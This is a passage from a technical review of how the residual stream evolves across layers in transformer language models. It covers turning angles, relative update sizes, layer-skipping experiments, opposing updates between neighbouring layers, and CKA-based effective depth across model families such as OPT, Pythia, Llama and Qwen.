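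The experiment confirms that weight decay limits the stream's length, but it doesn't show whether decay weakens late layers in particular. If decay shortened every update by the same factor, the stream would also be shorter, but r would hardly change beyond the first few layers. Testing Figliolia and Millidge's argument would require measuring r at each depth for each strength of decay.

### The Curse of Depth argument

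Many deep layers seem to contribute little, a problem Sun and colleagues call the Curse of Depth. They attribute it to the stream's growing variance, which they argue turns deep pre-norm layers into near-identity maps that return their input almost unchanged. Their proposed remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, shrinks the normalised inputs of deeper layers.

Their argument uses the derivative of a layer, a matrix that describes how a small change in the layer's input changes its output. For an output h + f(h), the derivative is the identity matrix I, which comes from the skip connection, plus the derivative of f. In a pre-norm layer, f depends only on the direction of h. If h becomes twice as long, the same small change alters its direction half as much, and so changes f half as much. Xiong and colleagues prove that the derivative of the normalisation shrinks in proportion to 1/‖h‖. *The Life Cycle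 of a Massive Activation* (2026) accordingly describes the length of the state as having little effect on the forward pass but a significant effect on the backward pass, which computes the derivatives for training.

The first step is a recursion for the variance σ² of the state. Sun and colleagues assume that states and weights follow independent Gaussian distributions with mean zero, that attention is nearly uniform and that the weights have the same scale at every depth. They allow for a correlation between update and state, and after dropping constants they obtain

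$$\sigma_{l+1}^2 = \sigma_l^2\left(1+\frac{1}{\sigma_l}\right)$$

From this they conclude that the variance grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. If updates and states are independent with mean zero, their correlation vanishes and the variance grows linearly, which is equivalent to the square-root law. *Transforming Rank* found linear growth in its untrained networks.

The exponential limit is very loose. Sun and colleagues derive it by replacing every 1/σ with its value at the first layer, although 1/σ shrinks as the variance grows. The exact recursion adds σ to σ² at each layer, so σ rises by about 1/2 per layer and the variance grows roughly quadratically. From an initial value of 1, the variance reaches about 2,500 after 100 layers, whereas the exponential limit is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

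In the second step, they bound the size of the derivative of the whole network, from the first layer's input to the last layer's output:

$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial y_L}{\partial x_1}\right\rVert \le \prod_{l=1}^{L-1}\left(1+\frac{A}{\sigma_l}+\frac{B}{\sigma_l^2}\right)$$

A and B depend on the network's weights and dimensions. If the variance grows exponentially, the terms shrink so quickly that the product stays below a fixed number no matter how many layers the network has. Sun and colleagues infer that very deep layers must be close to identity maps.

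A bound on the whole product does not imply that each layer is close to the identity. If every layer rotated its input by 90 degrees, the derivative of the whole stack would have size 1 at any depth, yet no layer would be close to the identity. The converse also fails. In the untrained network, each layer turns the state less than the one before, but the variance grows linearly, so the product increases without limit.

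The individual factors support the conclusion better. If A and B stay fixed while σ grows, the derivative of each successive layer approaches I. But if the weights have a fixed scale and the inputs are normalised, the length of the updates is bounded, so the variance cannot keep growing exponentially. Exponential growth requires weights or normalisation factors that increase with depth, as they appear to in GPT2-XL. A and B then increase too, so the argument cannot treat them as constants, and A/σ need not shrink.

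A layer can have a derivative equal to I without being an identity map. For example, a layer that adds the same vector b to every state h has this derivative, because a small change in h passes through unchanged. If b is long relative to h, the layer can still turn the state by a large angle.

Measurements support the claim about derivatives better than the theorem does. Muhtar and colleagues trained models with 12 to 32 layers and computed the difference between each layer's derivative and the identity matrix I. This difference shrank with depth, while the variance after the last layer was higher in deeper models. Together, these trends are consistent with Sun and colleagues' explanation, but they don't establish that variance caused the difference to shrink. Muhtar and colleagues describe their own variance theorems as qualitative because the theorems leave out correlations between attention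 heads and the way training links weights to states.

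## What the measurements show from the first layer to the last

The growth of the stream doesn't determine how far each layer turns it, so r, c and the turning angle have to be measured in trained models. In most open models, the first layer turns the state by a large angle, the middle layers turn it much less, and a layer at or near the end turns it sharply again. How far the middle layers turn the state and the sign of c vary more across models.

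### Slow change in the OPT models

Liu and colleagues published an early set of these measurements in *Deja Vu*. They ran web text from the C4 dataset through seven sizes of OPT, a family of language models that Meta released in 2022, and compared each token's states at consecutive layers. The first layer changed the state's direction far more than any other. From the second layer on, the cosine between consecutive states was above 0.95 in every size, which means a turn of less than about 18 degrees. In OPT-175B it was about 0.99.

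The cosine similarity between states also fell as the number of layers separating them grew. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) likewise reports that neighbouring states are very similar and that changes accumulate over depth.

To explain the high cosines between input and output, Liu and colleagues looked at each sublayer separately. Outside the first layer, the state was much longer than the update, and the cosine between the two was close to 0. The difference in length explains why input and output are so similar. Liu and colleagues also use it to explain the near-zero cosine between state and update, but cosine does not depend on length. In OPT-175B's 12,288 dimensions, unrelated directions would produce roughly the same value.

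Their appendix also confirms that normalisation sets the length of the states to about the square root of the model's width. At every depth, the normalised states were about 85 long in OPT-30B, which has a width of 7,168, and about 110 long in OPT-175B, which has a width of 12,288.

Liu and colleagues wanted to make the models faster. For any one token, most attention heads and MLP neurons produce little output. By keeping only those with large outputs, they could leave out up to 80% of the heads and 95% of the neurons and still get similar predictions. This saves time only if the system can select the heads and neurons it needs before loading them, so they trained small networks to predict the selection from the state. Running such a predictor just before each layer would have delayed the computation. Instead, while one layer was computing, the predictor used that layer's input to choose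 the heads and neurons for the next layer.

The method works because the input changes direction only slightly between the two layers, which makes the next layer's input predictable. That layer's update was still needed, so the system computed the parts of it with the largest outputs. With about 75% of the parameters left out for each token, OPT-175B kept its average accuracy and generated text 1.8 to 2 times faster than with Nvidia's optimised software.

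### Turning angles and model depth

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured how far each layer turns the residual stream state in several model families, using 4,800 web documents (about 2 million tokens). In Pythia-410m, a 24-layer model from EleutherAI, the first and last layers turned the state by nearly 90 degrees, while most middle layers turned it by about 26 degrees. The first and last layers also changed its length the most. For about 0.4% of tokens, mostly the first ones in their documents, the state stopped turning early.

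If a layer's update is perpendicular to the state, turning the state by 26 degrees (a cosine of 0.90) takes an update nearly half as long as the state, while a cosine of 0.99 takes one about a seventh as long. Middle layers in both Pythia-410m and OPT-175B leave the state's direction "similar", but the updates in Pythia-410m may be more than three times as long relative to the state.

Depth probably explains part of the difference between the families. Across the Pythia models, the first and last layers turned the state by similarly large angles regardless of depth, while the average angle in the middle layers was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. Extending this rule from 24 layers to OPT-175B's 96 gives 6.4 degrees, or a cosine of 0.994, which is close to the measured 0.99. But the smaller OPT models also stayed above 0.95, so depth can't explain the whole difference.

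Relative update sizes fall with depth too, though more slowly. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) divides the length of each layer's update by the length of the layer's output, which gives a slightly smaller number than r. The mean was 0.54 at 12 layers, 0.29 to 0.37 at 32 to 40 layers, and 0.18 at 64. It would have reached 0.10 at 64 layers if it had fallen in inverse proportion to depth, or 0.23 if it had fallen in inverse proportion to the square root of depth, as in an untrained network. The decline may be slower partly because the mean includes the first and last layers, whose large turns do not shrink.

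The large turn at the end develops during training. *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (Shibata, Yano and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models from the Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families on 100 passages from LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. In most middle layers, the cosine between input and output was above 0.8. In seven of the eight models, the final layer's cosine was 0.09 to 0.44 lower than the previous layer's.

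Pythia and OLMo have public versions saved during training, so Shibata and colleagues could track this drop over time. In the Pythia model with 12 billion parameters, the drop grew from 0.02 after a fifth of training to 0.20 at the end. The researchers also trained two small models on the same 100 billion tokens but for different numbers of steps. The drop was 0.04 in the model trained for 20,000 steps and 0.14 in the one trained for 200,000. A skip connection alone therefore doesn't produce the drop.

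### Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues measured r and c for each of the 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B on ten random questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems.

The relative update size was fairly steady through the first half of the model, fell sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. The square-root law for untrained networks instead predicts a smooth decline that is steepest at the beginning. The stream grew quickly with depth and the updates grew more slowly, but the sudden drop in the middle must come from something the model learned.

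The sign of c changed at about the same depth. The value of c was near zero in the first layer, mostly positive for a short stretch, and then negative for most of the rest of the first half, before turning positive around the middle. If a negative c means that a layer erases features and a positive c means that it strengthens them, the model spends much of its first half removing content and its second half reinforcing what is left. That interpretation is uncertain because features overlap and a single update can erase some while strengthening others.

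The cosine between a layer's input and output shows little of this structure. In Llama 3.1 70B it was very high, often close to 1, in both halves of the model. Updates that are small relative to the state are enough to explain these values, though Csordás and colleagues attribute them to anisotropy, the tendency of states from different tokens to point in similar directions.

The ten questions contain many tokens, but they are all maths problems in similar language, so the profile may differ for code or conversation. The appendix repeats the measurements on other models, and Llama 3.1 8B and 405B have a similar drop near the middle, but these measurements use the same kind of question.

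### Skipping one layer at a time

Csordás and colleagues next tested whether later layers depend on what earlier layers add. They ran a prompt through Llama 3.1 70B and recorded every state. Then they ran it again with one layer skipped, so that the layer's input passed on unchanged, and let the consequences spread through the rest of the model. For each later layer l, they computed the relative change in its update,

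$$\frac{\lVert f_l - \bar f_l \rVert}{\lVert f_l \rVert}$$

where f_l is the update in the normal run and f̄_l the update in the run with the skipped layer. They took the largest value over all tokens and prompts, because a model might use some dependencies only rarely.

Skipping a layer in the first half strongly changed the updates from later layers, while skipping one in the second half affected them much less. Some of this difference follows from the geometry, because skipping an update with a small r changes the direction of the later layers' input only slightly.

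Late layers still mattered for the model's answer, since skipping one changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping an early one. The late layers therefore seem to contribute to the prediction largely independently of one another.

In a second version of the test, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only for tokens up to a chosen position in the text and measured changes only at later positions. Layers in the second half had almost no effect there, apart from a few near the very top.

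This result arises partly because information can reach another token only through attention in a higher layer, and late layers have few layers above them. That can't explain why the effect drops near the middle, where about 40 layers remain. A more likely explanation is that the first half of the layers gathers information that later tokens need, while the second half works on the current token's prediction.

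The logit lens, which reads predictions from intermediate states, supports this. At about the depth where c changes sign, its predictions began to approach the model's final output, and its five most likely tokens increasingly matched the model's final top five.

In another test, Csordás and colleagues removed one layer's contribution from the input of each later layer, without letting the change spread further. Although the dependence between layers is weak on average, a few pairs showed strong effects, including some whose layers were far apart. These pairs may be part of mechanisms that need several layers, such as induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

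### What extra layers do

If deeper models change the residual stream's direction less at each layer, they may be spreading the same computation over more layers or performing computations that shallower models cannot. Csordás and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters. For each pair of layers from the two models, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's state from the smaller model's, and measured the error relative to the length of the larger model's state vector.

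Layers at the same relative depth matched best. For example, a layer halfway up the small model best predicted a layer about halfway up the large one. If the large model had first completed the small model's computations and then used its extra layers for entirely new ones, the small model's last layers should have matched a layer well below the top of the large one. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the large model stretches the same computation over more layers.

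The result is weaker evidence against new computation within each layer. Even the best available map can miss part of the larger model's state, and that part could contain something new. The test also covers only one pair of models, because training all the maps took 80 days of GPU time.

Csordás and colleagues also tested whether models use more layers on harder problems. They computed a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens, using 20 examples for each level of difficulty. The score did not increase for harder problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, or for questions that needed more reasoning steps. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing a token's state with an uninformative average affected the answer to an arithmetic problem only at layers up to about the middle of the model, regardless of which step the token belonged to.

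By contrast, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, found limited evidence that some models use more layers for harder problems. They gave models stories describing chains of two to ten family relationships, and the model had to name the resulting relationship in one token. In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the right answer began to appear in the logit lens several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference. Curth and colleagues looked only at the token that produces the answer. The depth score combines effects across many tokens, so it could miss a shift in one of them.

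Training may also affect how much of its depth a model uses. In small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on arithmetic, later steps of a calculation used deeper layers. The effect was stronger when the models were trained to predict only the answer, rather than both the question and the answer, and in a design that reuses the same weights at every depth. They based this finding on inspecting a few examples by hand.

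Among 132 base models on a public leaderboard, Csordás and colleagues found that deeper models generally performed better, even after accounting for width.

### Three phases

In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) divide a model's layers into phases according to where a state holds information about the next token. They studied eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For every layer, they trained a lens, a linear correction to the state that lets the final scoring matrix predict the model's output from it. They took the subspace defined by the directions each lens corrects most strongly and compared these subspaces between neighbouring layers.

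The similarity between neighbouring subspaces rose over the first layers, stayed nearly level through the middle and fell towards the end. The two bends in this curve mark the boundaries between phases, on average at about 20% and 79% of depth. On some 16 million tokens of mixed text, the phases also differed in other ways:

| | First phase | Middle phase | Last phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of depth | 20% | 59% | 21% |
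| Number of directions the states spread over | Rises | Stable | Roughly constant |
| Absolute value of c | Low | Lowest in 7 of 8 models | Highest in all 8 |
| Length of updates | Grows | Grows | Grows sharply, up to tenfold |

Lombardo and colleagues propose that the model collects several candidates for the next token in the first phase, raises one above the others in the middle phase, and rewrites it in the last phase in directions that the scoring matrix can read. The logit lens results are consistent with this account. When applied without a trained correction, the scoring matrix picked out the model's final token at about 1% of positions in the first phase and at 30 to 50% in the last. The account could also explain the large turns near the output, since a state has to change direction to become readable. The evidence is correlational, because Lombardo and colleagues did not alter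 the states and measure the effect.

Their last phase fits the other measurements well, since it includes the final layers where Shibata and colleagues found jumps and where r rose again in Llama 3.1 70B. It begins before those changes, because it covers the last fifth of the layers, which is 16 layers in an 80-layer model. The updates grow tenfold, but r does not necessarily rise, because the state grows longer too.

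The middle phase widened as models got deeper, while the other two phases stayed nearly the same size, which agrees with what Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues found about depth. In the Qwen2.5 models, the last phase had about the same number of layers at every depth, so the boundary at 79% is an average rather than a fixed proportion.

Neither boundary matches the midpoint change in Llama 3.1 70B, but the method could hardly have placed a boundary there. Lombardo and colleagues looked for one bend in each half of the model, at the point furthest from a straight line between the ends of that half. The midpoint is an end of both lines, so its distance from them is always zero. They also averaged the absolute value of c, which cannot show a change from negative to positive. A model could therefore have both their three phases and a change of sign at the midpoint.

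### What recurs and what varies

Large changes at the first layer and smaller turns in the middle recur in very different samples:

| Study | Models and text | First layers | Middle layers | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deja Vu* | 7 OPT models, C4 | Low cosine | Cosine above 0.95 | Cosine above 0.95 |
| Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues | Pythia-410m, 2 million tokens | Nearly 90° | About 26° | Nearly 90° |
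| Shibata and colleagues | 8 open models, 100 passages | Not the focus | Cosine mostly above 0.8 | Cosine drops in 7 of 8 |
| Csordás and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B, 10 questions | c near 0 | r drops, c turns positive | r rises again |

The large turn at the end is common but not universal. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues found that OPT's last layer does not turn the state very far on average, which agrees with the high cosines in *Deja Vu*. They suggest that OPT's last few layers together do what a single layer does in other models. In Gemma-7B the largest jump comes at the second-to-last layer, and in Phi-2 there is a smaller one two layers before the final layer. Shibata and colleagues attribute these two exceptions to unusual training: Gemma-7B was trained on a growing share of high-quality text towards the end, and Phi-2 started from the weights of a smaller model. They did not test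 either explanation.

Small relative updates are also common in the second half of the layers, but the extent varies by model. In the Qwen 3 models, the relative size of late updates fell less than in Llama, especially in the 14-billion-parameter version. In the 32-billion-parameter version, relative updates were smaller in the early layers than in the late ones. Its early layers also hardly depended on one another's results from previous tokens. It began combining information across tokens at around layer 40, and most of this happened in a single layer.

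Similar patterns appear outside human language. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) repeated the skipping test with 40 protein sequences on 26 protein models from seven families. These models learn from sequences of amino acids, and some predict hidden amino acids from both sides instead of predicting the next one. In most of the models, skipping a late layer had little effect on later computation at other positions. The models that did not work from left to right also had a stretch of early layers with weak effects. In one of these, ESM3, the earliest layers had the weakest effects. Late layers can therefore have weak effects even in models that are not trained to predict the next word.

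Some researchers treat a high cosine between a layer's input and output as a sign that the layer is redundant, and several pruning methods use it to choose which layers to remove. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports cosines above 0.95 in late-middle layers (layers 23 to 28 in one case) and labels these layers "idle". Yet a layer with a cosine of 0.95 adds an update at least 31% as long as its input. The same cutoff would also label nearly every layer of every OPT model idle. Middle layers turn the state less in deeper models, so the same threshold means something different in a 24-layer model than in a 96-layer one.

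*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that the updates of adjacent layers partly oppose each other in five of seven model families, with cosine similarities typically between −0.3 and −0.15.

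## How updates combine over many layers

Halfway through a large model, the residual stream contains the updates of dozens of layers. The angle between its current and starting directions depends on how those updates point relative to one another, so it cannot be calculated from the turn at any single layer.

### Many small turns

Suppose again that the embedding and every update have length 1, and that all of them are perpendicular to one another. Let state l be the sum of the first l of these vectors, starting with the embedding. A later state m contains everything in state l plus further vectors perpendicular to it. The dot product of the two states is therefore the squared length of state l, which is l. Dividing by their lengths, √l and √m, gives

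$$\cos(h_l, h_m) = \frac{l}{\sqrt{l}\,\sqrt{m}} = \sqrt{\frac{l}{m}}$$

The angle between states 79 and 80 is 6.4 degrees (cosine 0.994). The angle is 45 degrees between states 40 and 80 (cosine 0.707) and 84 degrees between states 1 and 80.

The 40 turns between states 40 and 80 add up to about 300 degrees. The overall turn is much smaller because each turn goes in a new direction. If all 40 went the same way in one plane, they would carry the state most of the way around a circle.

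If the updates are perpendicular but differ in length, the cosine between two states is the earlier state's length divided by the later state's. The cosine across several layers is then the product of the single-layer cosines. At 0.99 per layer, as in OPT-175B, 95 layers would bring the cosine down to 0.38, an angle of 67 degrees.

The difference between the states at two distant layers also contains information that the model can use. In *Write Back the Δ*, Ye, Hu and colleagues added vectors from layer 11 of Gemma3-1B back into the state at layer 4, scaling each addition to the same length so that only its direction varied. Perplexity was 30.77 with no addition, 29.70 when they added the whole layer 11 state, and 29.21 when they added only the difference between the two states. Adding the layer 4 state to itself raised perplexity to 31.11. The difference also worked best in three larger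 models.

The path from an early state to the final one bends. With perpendicular updates of length 1, 40 steps move the state only √40, or about 6.3, from where it started, compared with 40 on a straight path. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, found bends in trained models too. They compared each intermediate state with its own final state and with the final states of 1,023 other passages. On a straight path, once a state is closer to its own final state than to another passage's, it stays closer. In the trained models, some states later became closer to another passage's final state again, as measured by cosine.

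Mudarisov and colleagues also found that in the intermediate layers of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, a state can turn towards its final direction without getting nearer to its final position. For example, if a state grows from 0.5 to 0.8 times its final length while its cosine with the final state rises from 0.25 to 0.4, its distance from the final state is the same before and after, equal to the final state's length.

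### Neighbouring updates partly cancel

In trained models, the updates of adjacent layers can partly cancel each other. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues compared the updates of every pair of layers on about 100,000 tokens of text. In the Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 families, the updates of adjacent layers had an average cosine of about −0.2, with some pairs as low as −0.4. If two updates have the same length, a cosine of −0.2 means the later one removes a fifth of the earlier one.

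Updates from layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or pointed slightly the same way. The opposition was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show it. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, may explain these exceptions, but they did not test this.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosines for individual tokens and layer pairs formed two clusters, a large one near −0.2 and a smaller one near 0.1. The researchers counted a pair as a correction if its cosine was below −0.1, where the two clusters separate.

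The researchers checked this cutoff against two chance baselines. For random directions in the model's 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of −0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero. But real updates use some directions more than others. In the layers with the most correction, 500 to 800 directions account for 80% of the variation, which makes chance alignment more likely. So the researchers also compared a layer's update for one token with the next layer's update for a different token. These cosines had a standard deviation of 0.033, which puts −0.1 about three standard deviations from their average. Coincidence is therefore unlikely, but this does not show that the later layer responds to the earlier one.

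The opposition develops during pretraining. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training, began to appear in the middle layers at 21%, and then strengthened and spread. Two OLMo 2 models showed the same pattern.

The opposition between successive updates is also strong in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, whose normalised updates should make the stream's length more predictable. This is some evidence against the possibility that a sublayer writes too much because normalisation removes the state's length from its input, and that the next layer then removes the excess.

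The number of corrections also depends on the token. In text that Llama 3.1 8B generated from 100 prompts, a line break had 12.4 corrections on average, the word "sustainability" had 7.6, and the start-of-text marker had none. Patrawala and colleagues propose that corrections are more common on tokens whose meaning depends on context, such as numbers and punctuation. A separate test on long documents supports this idea: the number of corrections per token rose by about one for each additional 1,000 tokens of context.

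The ranking of individual tokens is weaker evidence. "Jul" and "Today" are near the top, but each occurs exactly 100 times, with the same count every time. They probably come from an identical header in all 100 conversations, so each amounts to one observation.

### How the next layer responds

Patrawala and colleagues tested whether a layer depends directly on the one before it by scaling the earlier layer's update in the later layer's input from zero to twice its normal size. The larger they made it, the more strongly the later layer's update opposed it, in a nearly linear relationship. When they removed the earlier update, the later layer's update often pointed in the same direction as the missing one, which partly restored it. This is good evidence of direct dependence, although removing an update entirely puts the model in a state it would not normally reach.

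The next layer could be shrinking the whole update evenly or removing only parts of it. To find out, the researchers computed the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of the layer's update. They averaged J with its transpose and found the eigenvectors of the result. Each eigenvector is a direction v with a number λ, its eigenvalue. If the earlier layer adds a small vector along v, the next layer's response along v is λ times that vector, so a fraction 1 + λ remains:

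| λ | What remains along v |
|---|---|
| −1 | Nothing |
| 0 | The original addition |
| 0.5 | One and a half times the original addition |

Across 50 cases with correction, the eigenvalues of the 50 eigenvectors that contributed most to each earlier update clustered around −1 and 0.5, so the next layer cancelled some parts of the update and strengthened others. In 50 cases without correction, the eigenvalues had a single peak at 0.

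This rules out uniform shrinking for the directions examined, but those directions make up only a little over 15% of the update's variance. The Jacobian is also an approximation for small changes. Its error was about 5% when the earlier update was changed by up to a tenth of its size, but the analysis concerns the whole update. The nearly linear response in the scaling test makes it more plausible that the approximation extends that far.

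Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes those that do not fit the context. For example, at the token "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next layer might remove the first two. They call this "propose-and-reject" and say they did not test it. Testing it would require identifying what the cancelled parts of an update mean.

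If the idea is right, it affects methods that search for features in a single layer, such as sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a state or an update as the sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary, in which each vector ideally has a recognisable meaning. Some of the features it finds would be proposals that the next layer is about to remove. Patrawala and colleagues connect this to an earlier finding that, for one such dictionary, a language model judged more than half of the active features irrelevant or only vaguely related to the text. Poorly learned features or poor descriptions could also produce that result. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, could in principle represent the correction as well.

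Corrections could also make steering harder. Steering adds a feature's vector to the stream to change what a model writes, and it sometimes requires up to ten times the feature's normal maximum value. The next layer may be cancelling part of the addition. The length of the state vector could also explain this, because adding a relatively short vector barely changes the state's direction, even if no later layer cancels any of it.

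### CKA and cosine

Cosine similarity compares two states of the same token. Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares whole layers by asking whether they treat the same inputs as similar. It starts by subtracting the average state at each layer. Then it takes the dot product of the states for every pair of inputs and collects the results in a table K. The CKA of layers l and m is the cosine similarity between their two tables, treated as long vectors:

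$$\text{CKA}(l, m) = \frac{K_l \cdot K_m}{\lVert K_l\rVert\,\lVert K_m\rVert}$$

CKA ranges from 0 to 1. Applying the same rotation to all the states at one layer leaves their dot products unchanged, so CKA doesn't change. If a layer rotated every state by 90 degrees in the same way, the cosine between input and output would be 0, but CKA would be 1. Reversing the sign of every state doesn't change CKA either, but it gives a cosine of −1.

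Cosine similarity can also be high when CKA is low. Suppose every state consists of a shared part of length 10 and an input-specific part of length 1. If a layer replaced only the input-specific part with something unrelated, the cosine between the layer's input and output would still be 0.99. CKA would be near 0, because it subtracts the average state, which removes the shared part.

Cosine similarity and CKA often agree in networks with skip connections. *Tracing Representation Progression* (Jiang, Zhou and Zhu, 2024) compared each layer of a small vision transformer with its last layer and found that the two measures followed the same trend. The paper subtracted the average state before computing the cosine, which removes one source of disagreement.

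Jiang and colleagues then trained two nine-layer MLPs to recognise handwritten digits, one with skip connections and one without. They applied the final classifier to every layer to see how well it could read that layer's states. CKA with the last layer followed both the cosine similarity and the classifier's accuracy in the network with skip connections, but followed neither in the network without them. They conclude that skip connections prevent layers from rotating their states freely.

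A small update can turn the state only slightly, but these rotations could accumulate over many layers. If 20 layers each turned all states by 5 degrees in the same direction within the same plane, the total rotation would be 100 degrees. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) between the first and last states would still be 1, because CKA is unaffected by a rotation applied to all states.

Skip connections alone may not be enough to keep layers in the same coordinates. Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026), in *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, trained 16-layer networks on handwritten digits. For each layer, they found the input direction that its weight matrix amplifies most, and then compared these directions between neighbouring layers, ignoring sign:

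| Network | Average cosine between neighbours |
|---|---|
| Skip connections and a nonlinear function | 0.96 |
| Skip connections only | 0.26 |
| Nonlinear function only | 0.36 |

Without a nonlinear function, one layer can rotate its output and the next can undo the rotation. The network's predictions stay the same, so training does not discourage such rotations. A nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately prevents this cancellation. Transformers have both skip connections and nonlinear functions, so neighbouring layers should mostly share coordinates. But the experiment compared weights in small networks, so it gives only indirect evidence about how far states rotate in a language model.

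### Effective depth

In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein use CKA to summarise how similar all the states in a model are. (Other work uses "effective depth" for different measures.) Their formula is equivalent to one divided by the average CKA over all pairs of layers, including each layer paired with itself. For a model with L layers,

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{m=1}^{L}\text{CKA}(l,m)}$$

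The effective depth is 1 if all layers have a CKA of 1 with one another. It is L if every pair of different layers has a CKA of 0, because only the L pairs of a layer with itself then contribute.

It might seem that a model in which every layer adds something new should have an effective depth near L, but the skip connection prevents this. Suppose the updates are uncorrelated across inputs and all have the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how they vary from one input to another. Leaving out the embedding, state l has covariance lΣ and state m has covariance mΣ. The covariance between them is also lΣ, because they share only the first l updates. In terms of covariances, CKA is the squared size of the shared covariance divided by the sizes of the two separate ones. For l no larger than m, this gives

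$$\text{CKA}(l,m) = \frac{l^2}{l\,m} = \frac{l}{m}$$

This is the square of the cosine √(l/m) for perpendicular updates. To add up the whole table, take layer m together with all earlier layers. Its pair with itself contributes 1. Its pairs with earlier layers, counted in both orders, contribute 2(1 + 2 + … + (m − 1))/m, which equals m − 1. Layer m therefore contributes m in total, and the sum over all layers is L(L + 1)/2. Dividing L² by this sum gives the reference value

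$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{2L}{L+1}$$

The reference is always below 2. A model with 32 layers that each add something entirely new would have an effective depth of 1.94.

Gahtan and colleagues measured 16 language models on 10,000 passages of educational web text. Fifteen were 21 to 44% below the reference, so their states were more alike than uncorrelated updates of equal size would make them. Models from the same family had similar gaps. The table shows six of the 16:

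| Model | Layers | Effective depth | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 1.46 | 1.92 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 1.15 | 1.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 1.47 | 1.94 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 1.54 | 1.94 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 1.34 | 1.97 |

Gemma-3-12B was the only model above the reference, and it fell below when the researchers excluded the first token or gave all tokens equal length.

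To find out what causes the gap, they calculated more realistic references for each model. Using the model's actual update sizes, but still assuming uncorrelated updates, did not close the gap. For Llama-3.1-8B, this reference was about 2.5, further from the measured 1.47 than the earlier reference. Including the embedding made little difference. Adding the average CKA between updates lowered the Llama reference to about 1.06. In all 16 models, this addition moved the reference from above the measured value to below it. Correlated updates therefore more than account for the gap, and the real states are more varied than the average correlations predict.

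Gahtan and colleagues warn that a low effective depth does not show that layers go unused. Even the reference model, whose layers all add something new, scores below 2. Untrained networks also have low values, about 1.1 for the Llama-3.1-8B design and 1.5 for Qwen3.5-4B. Within the Qwen3.5 family, models with a lower effective depth relative to their number of layers did better on two benchmarks. Those models were also larger, so the low values did not necessarily help, but they clearly did not prevent good performance.

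In another experiment, the researchers trained a 12-layer model on Shakespeare's text and multiplied the skip path by a factor below 1, as He and colleagues did in image networks. A factor of 0.75 left the effective depth at about 1.1. A factor of 0.25 raised it to 3.2, but the model learned only how common each character is. The increase therefore reflected the weaker skip path rather than layers contributing more useful computation.

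### How opposed updates can produce similar states

In Llama 3.1 8B, neighbouring updates partly cancel, yet the states are more alike than the reference predicts. These findings can both be true, partly because neighbours make up only a small share of all pairs. Forty updates form 39 neighbouring pairs and 741 other pairs. The table returns to vectors of length 1 and varies the cosine between them:

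| Cosine between neighbours | Cosine between all other pairs | States 79 and 80 | States 40 and 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.994 | 0.707 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0.990 | 0.704 |
| −0.2 | 0.02 | 0.997 | 0.891 |
| −0.2 | 0.05 | 0.999 | 0.951 |

Opposition between neighbouring updates shortens states 40 and 80 by about 22% each, so it hardly changes the cosine between them. A cosine of 0.02 between all other pairs of updates has a much larger effect on it. Patrawala and colleagues found that updates from layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or slightly aligned, which is compatible with this value.

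The value of c provides a further check because the state is the sum of the embedding and all earlier updates, and an update can oppose the one just before it while still pointing along that sum. Curth and colleagues found that in most of their models, updates were nearly perpendicular to the state in the middle layers and increasingly aligned with it later. But Csordás and colleagues found mostly negative values of c in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B. Positive alignment with distant updates is therefore a better explanation for similar states in late layers than in early ones.

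The two studies also differ in that Patrawala and colleagues compared updates token by token, while Gahtan and colleagues averaged the states of up to 512 tokens in each passage before computing CKA. Averaging 512 unrelated vectors of equal length gives a vector less than a twentieth as long, but any component they share keeps its full length. If corrections mostly affect content specific to individual tokens, averaging would hide much of their effect.

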